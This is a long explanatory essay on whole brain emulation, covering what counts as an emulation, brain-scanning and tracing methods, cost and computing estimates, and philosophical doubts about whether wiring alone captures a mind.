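# Whole brain emulation: when it might arrive and whether humans could lose control of it

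## What a brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of running a working copy of a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on powerful hardware. A good enough copy would behave essentially like the original. People often call this "uploading", and most know it from science fiction. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain to that standard. Researchers have built models of a millimetre-long worm's nervous system, the brains of a young zebrafish and a fruit fly, and pieces of rodent brain, but all of these have large gaps. They have also run one very crude simulation at the scale of the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

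Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a brain, and synapses are the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. An emulation of a particular brain needs that brain's connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which at the resolution of single synapses. To simulate the brain's activity, it also needs a functional model, the equations and parameters that describe how each neuron and synapse behaves. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, compares scanning a brain's connections and their strengths to learning the weights of an artificial neural network.

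### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator lets a new computer run an old computer's software by reproducing what the old processor and memory did to the stored bits. It leaves out the old machine's electronics because they make no difference to the result. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the word to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

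They give a strict version too. Take a system whose state at time *t* is *x*(*t*), which receives inputs *I* and gives outputs *O*(*t*), so that

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A second system has its own state *X*(*t*), a rule *F* for moving from one state to the next, and an output function *G*. It simulates the first system if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, its states stay close to the first system's and its outputs match within a tolerance. It emulates the first system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because both systems go through the same steps, not because *G* was chosen to make them agree.

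No brain model could meet this definition for long. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences can grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains produce meaningful states despite being noisy. They therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, an emulated person could act differently from the original, as long as the original could have acted that way too.

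*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory from the trace that stores it, or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so very different brains could have produced the same pages.

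Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions do. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the survey, denies that language models are brain simulators because their architecture is unlike a brain's. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, written for lay readers, he calls language models widely successful brain simulations. The second usage fits the survey's definition, since a simulation has to match only outputs.

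### How far down the copy has to go

Both definitions contain the phrase "level of description" or "level of detail", and the choice of level is important. A brain is made of cells, the cells of molecules and the molecules of atoms. Copying every atom would presumably work, but no one expects to do it. Emulation is practical only if the details below some level can be left out.

The physical idea behind this hope is scale separation. When the processes in a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, time or energy, the larger ones can be insensitive to the details of the smaller ones. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which atoms interact with an oscillating field, yet a physicist can predict the growth and decay of the beam's modes without following the atoms. Similarly, a computer's logic operations do not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluid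 lacks this separation because large and small eddies keep affecting one another, so a physicist can predict the large ones only by computing the small ones as well.

Whether a brain resembles the computer or the turbulent fluid is an open empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour. This is evidence against models that average over large groups of neurons. It is much weaker evidence against models that stop at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and connection strengths might replace the detailed chemistry, or models that track chemical concentrations but not single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom consider both kinds of model possible. They also accept that if there is no level below which detail can be ignored, whole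 brain emulation is infeasible.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" sets out eleven candidate levels of detail, from high-level modules like those of classic AI down to quantum interactions. More detailed levels require more computing power, while less detailed ones require more understanding, because the modeller has to know what a brain region computes before replacing it with something simpler. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose levels four to six. Level four tracks the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. Level five adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought less detailed models might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to represent the states of protein complexes.

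A 2007 poll of a small invited group is weak evidence, and later work has not settled the question. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary biological details as a central unresolved question. Their candidates include glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), direct electrical junctions between cells, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond. They propose to find out which ones matter by building complete models of small animals and seeing where the models fail.

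### The minimum, and what counts as whole

In the meantime, the field needs a rule for deciding which models count as brain emulations. The survey's rule is the "minimal brain emulation", a short list of properties that distinguish emulations from simulations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for the launched edition by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, gives the list in words. Schons's guide uses a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. The two standards differ most in the lower rows of the table.

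| Property | Minimal brain emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Some diversity | Diverse neurons and other cells |
| Model of each neuron | At least a point neuron | Detailed model with many compartments |
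| Timing | Timescale of neuronal firing | Milliseconds |
| Change with experience | Not on the list | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not on the list | Virtual body |

A point neuron model treats the whole cell as a single point that adds up its inputs. A compartment model divides the cell's branches into segments, each with its own voltage, and takes far more computation to run.

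A model can satisfy every item on the minimal list and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers measure by comparing the model's predictions with the living brain. A model that satisfies the list may also be unable to learn anything, because the list omits plasticity, the capacity of neurons and synapses to change.

The definition of "whole" has changed between editions. The September 2025 preprint counts a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the biological brain's neurons. The current threshold, given on the website, is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement that reprints the new executive summary, uses the same two figures for recordings of brain activity.

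The difference of five percentage points between the preprint's threshold and the current one affects how to classify the best-known insect model. In 2024 Philip Shiu, later a co-author of the survey, and colleagues at Berkeley published a model of the fruit fly brain built on its connectome. Schons writes in his essay that the model includes all 140,000 neurons, but in his guide he gives the number as just over 127,000. If the smaller count is right, the model covers about 91% of the fly's neurons, which meets the preprint's threshold but not the current one.

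### Whole and partial

The fly model also shows why counting neurons is a weak test of whether an emulation is whole. To reproduce feeding, the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the connectome. Each model neuron computed its firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections, and whether those connections excited or inhibited it. By Schons's account, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a grooming response. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, court, sing or learn. The result is good evidence that a connectome with simple neurons can reproduce one circuit, but it doesn't show what the rest of the brain would do if it were active.

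A partial emulation captures some of what makes a brain intelligent without being a whole brain or a person. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term for emulations of subsystems or small volumes of tissue. Models of mouse cortex aim at something of this kind. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, mentions a model with 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, out of about 70 million in the mouse brain. The fly model is an intermediate case because its wiring diagram is nearly complete but it has demonstrated very little of a fly's behaviour.

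### Individual and generic

An individual emulation copies one person, including that person's memories and character. A generic emulation combines data from many brains and behaves like a typical member of the species, without copying any one individual. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an individual emulation's activity should be closer to that of the original brain than to that of any other, and that it should keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise the emulation.

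In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI cannot show single cells or synapses, so they had to extrapolate the connections between neurons, and the simulation was not a true copy of that person's brain. According to Schons, they also cut the number of synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of biological time.

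That procedure could not copy the author's memories, because they depend on fine detail that the scan misses. The model also fails the minimal test because its wiring is a guess, so in the survey's terms it is a simulation with a human number of neurons. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a scale that would give a similar result. On that scale, a model's achievable fidelity depends more on the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, and on whether researchers can update them, than on its neuron count.

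### Learning and frozen

The 2026 memo on LessWrong groups the changes in a working brain by how fast they happen. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, through well-established biophysics. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over seconds, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain forms new synapses and removes old ones. Slower processes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood.

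The update rules are the part of the functional model that covers slow changes, which take minutes to years. An emulation without them, called a frozen emulation, cannot learn or form lasting memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that its behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes. A frozen emulation of a person might answer a question sensibly and then be unable to remember having heard it.

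One working example is BAAIWorm, a model of the worm *C. elegans* built by Chinese researchers. It links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, so that neural activity makes the body crawl and the movement changes what the model senses. The model cannot learn because its synaptic strengths never change, whereas a living worm, with some 300 neurons, can learn to associate a smell with an experience. The model also does not copy any specific worm. The memo calls BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole organism as of 2026.

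Sandberg and Bostrom require even a generic emulation to have the full learning capacity of its species, so a frozen human emulation would not qualify as one, however good its connectome was.

### Why the date matters, and what copying changes

Much of the interest in emulation outside neuroscience comes from the prospect of general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The memo discusses the hopes that emulation might be a safer route to such systems and that emulated people might supply large amounts of trusted thinking while AI is becoming powerful. Neither hope is worth much if human emulation arrives after that period. Schons began his research hoping that brain models would help align AI with human values, and he writes that the pace of AI development has made him less certain.

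Engineers who build de novo AI, meaning AI that is not a copy of any brain, also choose its structure and training, whereas people who copy a brain choose very little. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the copiers would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts interact, plus enough understanding to know which data matter, but could succeed without learning how the whole brain produces thought. A good copy would therefore have the original's motives, and its makers might not know how to change them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that such a copy would in a sense be an aligned or mostly aligned AI, but still considers it a large risk because an uploaded human could be both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

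## What a human emulation requires

To emulate a human brain, researchers would need a scan detailed enough to yield its connectome, a functional model of the brain, and a computer that can store and run the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. For a human brain, the first missing piece of data is a sufficiently detailed scan.

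### Two ways to see a synapse

A scan must show structures only tens of nanometres wide, a nanometre being a millionth of a millimetre. The gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, are about 50 nanometres across. To trace such fibres reliably, researchers want each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) to be 10 to 20 nanometres across. A light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, or about 550 along the line of sight, because light spreads out as a wave. Researchers must therefore either use something with a shorter wavelength than visible light or enlarge the brain tissue.

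Electron microscopy uses the first option. After death, technicians use chemicals to preserve the brain's structure and stain the tissue with compounds that bind to fats and other molecules. They cut the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one with a beam of electrons. Software lines up the images, traces each cell from one section to the next and marks the synapses, and people then check for mistakes. This method produced the finished connectomes of the worm and the fly.

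Electron microscopy has two drawbacks for a human brain. Cutting the brain from top to bottom into 30-nanometre slices would produce about three million sections, each as wide as the brain. No one can cut sections like that, so technicians would have to divide the brain into blocks first and rejoin billions of fibres across the cuts. The images are also grey, and they show shapes very well but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels are in a membrane. Those determine how strongly a synapse acts.

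Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a microscope can resolve finer detail. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and attach the tissue's proteins to the gel as it sets. They then soften the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction, moving the proteins farther apart. A second gel can enlarge the sample further. The effective resolution is the microscope's ordinary resolution divided by the expansion factor, so a 16-fold expansion improves a resolution of 250 nanometres to about 16.

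LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, is the most advanced demonstration of a method for tracing every cell. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the team expanded a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged it at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Because the method uses light, technicians can also add fluorescent antibodies that attach to particular proteins. Another group made more than 20 proteins visible in a single mouse specimen by repeatedly staining and imaging it.

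X-ray imaging is a third possibility, and it is much easier at lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, has reached an imaging speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, imaging a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But SYNAPSE's resolution is 300 nanometres, which is fine enough to map cells and long-range fibres but far too coarse to show synapses. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small frozen samples.

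### How long the microscopes would have to run

The LICONN team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of original tissue, or 0.001 cubic millimetres, in 6.5 hours. One microscope running day and night would therefore cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1,200,000 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 890,000 microscope-years.

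This total is based on the speed of one laboratory set-up, and faster microscopes exist. LICONN recorded 17 million voxels a second. ExA-SPIM, a microscope built for large expanded samples, records 946 million, or 56 times as many. If it could do the imaging LICONN requires at that rate, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

ExA-SPIM can't yet image finely enough for dense tracing. Its published resolution is 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, in tissue expanded four times. Expanding the tissue 16 times would improve those figures to about 60 and 190 nanometres, still three to four times coarser than LICONN's. The lower estimate is therefore for a machine with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution, which nobody has built. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a new lens, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to reach 50 to 150 nanometres across, still slightly too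 coarse for dense tracing. The estimate also covers only one pass over the tissue, and each further round of antibody staining adds another.

The best starting point for estimating electron microscopy time is a plan for scanning a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that this would take 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, according to Schons's summary. Nobody has carried out such a scan. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, assuming 500 cubic millimetres for the mouse, so the same machines would need about 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues think the multi-beam microscopes in a current American project would be slower, with 40 to 50 of them needing five years for one mouse brain.

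| Method | What the estimate rests on | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | LICONN's measured speed | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics | LICONN's sharpness at ExA-SPIM's speed; no such machine exists | 16,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Wellcome plan | A projection for the mouse | 240,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 91-beam machines | A projection for the mouse | 480,000 to 600,000 |

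All of these numbers are possible in principle. Dead tissue does not change, so thousands of microscopes can work on different blocks at once, for as long as it takes. A whole brain expanded 16 times in each direction would become about five cubic metres of gel, which would fit in a small room. The obstacle is industrial, because somebody would have to build the microscopes and move over a million one-millimetre blocks through a chemical process without losing or spoiling any that mattered. The scan destroys the brain, so if technicians forget to stain for a marker, or a region expands unevenly, the missing information may be lost for good.

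The largest piece of human brain yet imaged finely enough is a sliver of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. Its volume is about 1.05 cubic millimetres, which is 0.00009% of a 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain, or slightly less than one part in a million. Zanichelli and colleagues give two other figures. The 0.00007% in their text is roughly right for a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, at the top of the normal range, but the 0.000001% in one of their tables is too small by a factor of almost 90. In mice, the largest fully imaged and traced volume is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres.

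### From images to a wiring diagram

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels of 10 nanometres a side, so a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹. At two bytes each, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), in the middle of the survey's range of 2 to 2.8. As a check, scaling up the 1.4 petabytes of images from the sliver of temporal cortex gives 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain. Using voxels of 25 nanometres would cut the total about sixteenfold but risk losing the finest fibres.

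A list of 170 trillion synapses, with 16 bytes for each, would take 2.7 petabytes, about a millionth as much as the images of a human brain. Researchers could in principle trace the neurons in each block as they image it and then delete the images, but nobody could go back and check the tracing. Compressing the images is safer. One recent method shrinks electron-microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling later tracing. At that ratio, the images of a human brain would take about 19 exabytes, or 19 million terabytes.

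Tracing neurons used to look hopeless because software often breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and a person then has to scroll through the images to fix the mistakes. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, whose branches are much longer. People had fully checked only 104 of the about 16,000 neurons in the human sliver when the survey appeared. In 2023, Wellcome estimated that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion for humans to proofread.

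Two developments since then have changed expectations. PATHFINDER, software that Google Research released in 2025, includes a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. For each proposed join between two fragments, the network scores how closely the combined shape resembles a real neuron, and the software rejects joins that score poorly. Schons reports that this speeds up human proofreading about 80-fold, to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

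At that pace, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours to proofread. If those are hours of human attention, they amount to some 3,700 working years, which is a large project but a conceivable one. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about nine million working years. So an 80-fold improvement roughly solves proofreading for the mouse, but tracing a human brain needs software that hardly ever requires human help.

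E11 Bio, a non-profit, tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use harmless viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse brain, and each neuron takes up a random selection. After expanding the tissue, they stain for the markers one after another, so that each neuron shows its own combination, a kind of barcode. If every marker is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. That is far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, but the software only has to tell apart the neurons that a fragment might belong to. In a test on about ten million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did. They also let the software match pieces of a neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, which would help to rejoin fibres between blocks of tissue.

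The barcodes are less suited to emulating humans than mice because living cells must make the marker proteins. A person would therefore have to receive the viruses throughout the brain some time before death.

### Why the cost estimates are so far apart

Estimates for scanning one human brain range from a few billion dollars to about $100 billion, but the lowest and highest estimates measure different things.

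The low figure comes from the 16,000 microscope-years. An ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so enough of them to finish in a year would cost $2.8–4 billion. That covers only the microscopes, not the laboratory workers, antibodies, proofreading or storage. Storing the 19 exabytes of compressed images for a year would cost another $4.6 billion at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month. The estimate also assumes microscopes that nobody has built. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, with machines at the same price, a one-year scan would cost about $160–220 billion.

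The high figure comes from Schons, who expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars once software does nearly all the proofreading. He multiplies that by about 1,000 to get a hundred billion for the first human connectome. Later brains would cost tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already exist. This estimate at least covers a whole project, but it scales up from a mouse connectome that nobody has made. The factor of 1,000 is also optimistic, since a human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and about 2,400 times the volume. In the same essay, Schons budgets only tens of billions for an entire human emulation and says the cost could easily be ten times higher.

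Both figures assume that proofreading is nearly free. Scaling up Wellcome's 2023 estimate by volume, with its human proofreaders, would give $17–51 trillion.

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mapping a human connectome for $100 billion would require a cost of a little over $1 per neuron. A chart by Zanichelli and colleagues shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. That would be a further fall of about 100-fold within a few years, compared with about 165-fold over the past four decades, and it would have to be achieved for human neurons, which are much bigger than a fly's.

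### How neurons behave from moment to moment

A finished connectome would show that one neuron contacts another at 12 places, say, but not how large a signal passes at each of them or how the second neuron responds. The functional model has to supply this, and over milliseconds the physics is well understood. The simplest common equation, used for point neurons, treats the cell as a leaky container of electric charge:

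τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* *I*(*t*).

Here *V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *V*₀ its resting value, *I* the current arriving through the synapses, *R* the membrane's resistance, and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike, sends a signal to its targets, and resets. Compartment models can also simulate the separate ion channels that produce the spike.

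The constants in a brain model are hard to set correctly. A single model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of them, and detailed versions can have millions. Researchers adjust them until the model's behaviour matches recordings from living neurons. But very different settings can produce the same recorded activity, so a good match does not prove that the settings are right. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of mouse visual cortex, built at the Allen Institute in Seattle, that reproduced how often different kinds of neurons fired and which directions of movement they responded to most strongly. A later study found that the model did not match another measurement, the pattern of currents across the layers of cortex. The modellers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback connections.

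Passive recording can only suggest how neurons affect one another. Experimenters can learn about causes by making one neuron fire and watching what the others do. In worms, flies and mice they can do this with optogenetics, which gives neurons light-sensitive proteins so that a flash turns them on or off. Optogenetics isn't available for living human brains because it requires genetic modification and a way of getting light deep into the tissue. For people, researchers rely on electrodes placed during surgery and on slices of tissue that surgeons had to remove anyway, which can be kept alive for a while and tested cell by cell.

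Even passive recording falls well short of whole brains. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as complete if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once, and nobody has managed that in any animal. The best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, though the share drops below a third in freely crawling worms. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or a little over 1% of the brain's total, at two images a second, and many neurons can fire several times between images. In people, a probe inserted during surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes.

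More money would help researchers record neural activity in worms and fish, but it would not solve the problem in mammals. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single living neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse brain. Electrodes reach deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through. Researchers can image a dead brain gradually, but they have to record activity across the whole living brain at once. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the wiring of large brains to become available long before recordings of their activity.

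They propose to get around this by learning to predict function from structure. Researchers would record a small animal's neurons while it behaves, scan the same animal's brain, and look for features in the scan that predict what each neuron did. They would then apply the relationship to brains they can scan but not record. For one such dataset, a collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The team published the recordings in 2025 as a test for models that predict brain activity, and Schons expected the connectome to follow in 2026. He calls the general approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. No one knows yet whether a relationship learned from fish would hold for human cortex.

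### How neurons change

Everything above concerns a brain over a few seconds. The update rules, which cover slower changes, are harder to work out because the best instruments cannot observe those changes. Both kinds of microscopy that resolve synapses require dead, fixed tissue, so a scan captures each synapse only once. It shows the synapse's strength at death, but not how that strength developed or how it would have changed later.

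Comparing scans of two animals, one an hour further into learning than the other, would not show which differences came from the extra hour, because the two brains would differ anyway. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, and mouse brains vary with experience. Watching one living brain would avoid this problem, but the methods that leave an animal alive either blur the synapses or cover only tiny regions. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field still largely cannot track reliably how neurons change shape over time.

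Modellers have candidate rules for how synapses change. One of the best known strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the sending neuron fires just after. These rules summarise what happened when experimenters stimulated cells in particular patterns, and nobody knows how well they describe a brain in normal activity. Lasting changes also depend on enzymes, on which genes a cell switches on and on the proteins it then makes. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect these processes, but a rule based only on spike timing leaves them out.

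A more direct approach would be to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate each dish in a chosen way, fix it after a chosen time, and examine its molecules. Each dish would supply one before-and-after pair. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and more money would not shorten that. The total cost depends on how many pairs are needed, for which there is no good estimate. At $100 per pair, a million pairs would cost $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of the scan. A hundred million pairs would cost $10 billion, which is more than the lowest estimate for the scan. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a head.

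Much of what distinguishes one person from another is probably in the wiring, which the scan supplies, while the molecular machinery of learning is largely the same in everyone. If so, researchers would need to work out only once how learning changes the brain, with adjustments for individual genes, rather than repeat the work for every brain. Small errors in these rules would still matter, because they would build up as the emulation learned and could change its character.

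### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

The computing requirement is the easiest of the three to estimate, once somebody has chosen a level of detail. Take a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, each synapse tires and recovers over short periods, and the computer advances everything in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A neuron then costs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations a second. A synapse needs only about eight operations a step, or 80,000 a second, but there are far more synapses:

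86 billion neurons × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A human emulation requires a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), 98% of it for the synapses. Schons gives a similar round figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and puts the memory requirement at one to three petabytes.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. Its much higher advertised speeds apply to multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's computation but very little of an emulation's. The emulation would therefore need about 207,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone.

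Memory bandwidth at first raises the number of GPUs needed. A GPU has to fetch each synapse's data before it can update that synapse. With 16 bytes per synapse and 10,000 steps a second, the whole machine would have to read 27 exabytes every second. An H100 can move about three terabytes a second, so this would take nine million of them, and most of their computing capacity would be idle while they waited for data.

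Nearly all that traffic is wasted, however. Neurons in the human brain typically fire between once every two seconds and four times a second, so in almost every step almost every synapse receives no spike, and its state fades along a known curve. A program can leave the synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculate in one go how far its state has faded. This takes perhaps 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 a second. If neurons fire once a second on average, the number of operations for the synapses falls 800-fold. The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the total falls only about 44-fold.

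| What limits the machine | H100s if every synapse is updated at every step | H100s if synapses are updated only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic | 207,000 | 4,700 |
| Moving synapse data in and out of memory | 9,000,000 | 4,000 to 36,000 |
| Holding the synapse data | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The bottom row stays the same because the machine must store every synapse, including silent ones that need no arithmetic. At 16 bytes each, the synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so memory capacity determines the size of the machine. The range in the middle row assumes 64 bytes of traffic per spike and depends on how efficiently a GPU can retrieve scattered data. At the lowest efficiency, this traffic limits the machine as much as memory capacity does. The arithmetic will probably take more chips than the table shows, since GPUs handle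 irregular work poorly, but even if the saving were tenfold instead of 44-fold, it would need only 21,000 chips.

A fair range around the estimate of 34,000 GPUs is 10,000 to 40,000. Long-term learning requires the machine to store more about each synapse, which might double the data. Storing some of the numbers less precisely would bring the total down to about 3.5 petabytes, or some 44,000 H100s. Many synapses are weak, and if modellers could delete the weakest without changing the brain's behaviour, the data might shrink to one or two petabytes and the machine to between 12,000 and 25,000 H100s. The lower half of the range depends on deleting many of the synapses the scan was meant to capture, and nobody has tested whether a brain model would still work without them.

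A newer chip with 288 gigabytes of memory would cut these counts by more than two thirds. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest kind of neuron would take about 20,000 good current GPUs. He adds that communication between chips would still slow the model down, as it did in the Fudan simulation, where GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. Still, machines of roughly this size already exist, unlike the scan or the functional model.

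### Whether the wiring holds the mind

These estimates treat the brain as a network of neurons and synapses with a few numbers attached to each. Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2022) that this description may leave out things a mind depends on.

Mandelbaum argues that an emulation would need more than the connectome, because many things outside it affect the mind. Many enthusiasts hope that copying the connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind, even without understanding how it works. But serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, including many small proteins called peptides, can switch whole circuits on or off. Hormones from the adrenal and sex glands affect aggression. A drug can make someone sleepy, excited or delirious within minutes, presumably without rewiring anything.

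Mandelbaum then poses a dilemma. The mind may consist of functions that a computer could copy, but at a level below the neuron. In that case a scan must collect far more data, and emulation loses its advantage over other ambitious technologies. If it had to copy every molecule, it would be out of reach for the foreseeable future. Alternatively, consciousness may depend on the biological material itself, as the philosopher Ned Block has argued, so that no computer running a copy would be conscious. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that Block's theory is true, and he grants that two other leading theories are compatible with emulation. One holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, and the other that it is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once. He also dismisses the worry that an emulation would lack a body, since giving it senses and surroundings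 should be easy compared with copying the brain.

His premise about chemistry has good experimental support. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not follow the routes the connectome predicted, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses. A mouse brain contains at least 500 different peptides, and researchers have working sensors for only 12 to 15 signalling chemicals of this general kind.

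This objection applies mostly to the view that wiring alone is enough, which the field's technical writers do not hold. The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap mostly favoured models that include more than wiring, some as detailed as chemical concentrations. Schons lists hormones and other modulatory systems as requirements for any viable emulation. Expansion microscopy can already show some of the relevant proteins, such as the receptors that determine how a cell reacts to dopamine. The fact that a drug can act within minutes means that the model must track the drug's chemistry, but it doesn't mean that a scan must record every molecule.

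Mandelbaum only briefly discusses emulations that would need more than the wiring diagram but less than a complete molecular copy. If an emulation had to store 100 molecular quantities for each synapse, at four bytes apiece, its synapse data would grow 25-fold, to 68 petabytes, and fill the memory of about 850,000 H100s. This would be extremely expensive, but it is a different kind of obstacle from having to copy every molecule. The added detail would be a bigger problem for scanning. Staining can now show about 20 proteins in one sample, each round of staining requires another pass with the microscopes, and Schons concedes that hundreds of molecular labels might be necessary.

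Mandelbaum also cites the worm, whose connectome dates from 1986 and whose connections, he says, remain mostly a mystery. He overstates this, because experimenters have since identified neurons that control the worm's crawling rhythm, its reactions to smells and its switches between behaviours. Still, nobody has a satisfactory emulation, and Schons blames the difficulty of getting data. A crawling worm twists and swings its head too fast for any current software to keep track of all its neurons. Both explanations could be right, and a complete recording of a worm would help to separate them. If a model trained on all the wiring and electrical activity still failed, the missing chemistry would be the most likely cause.

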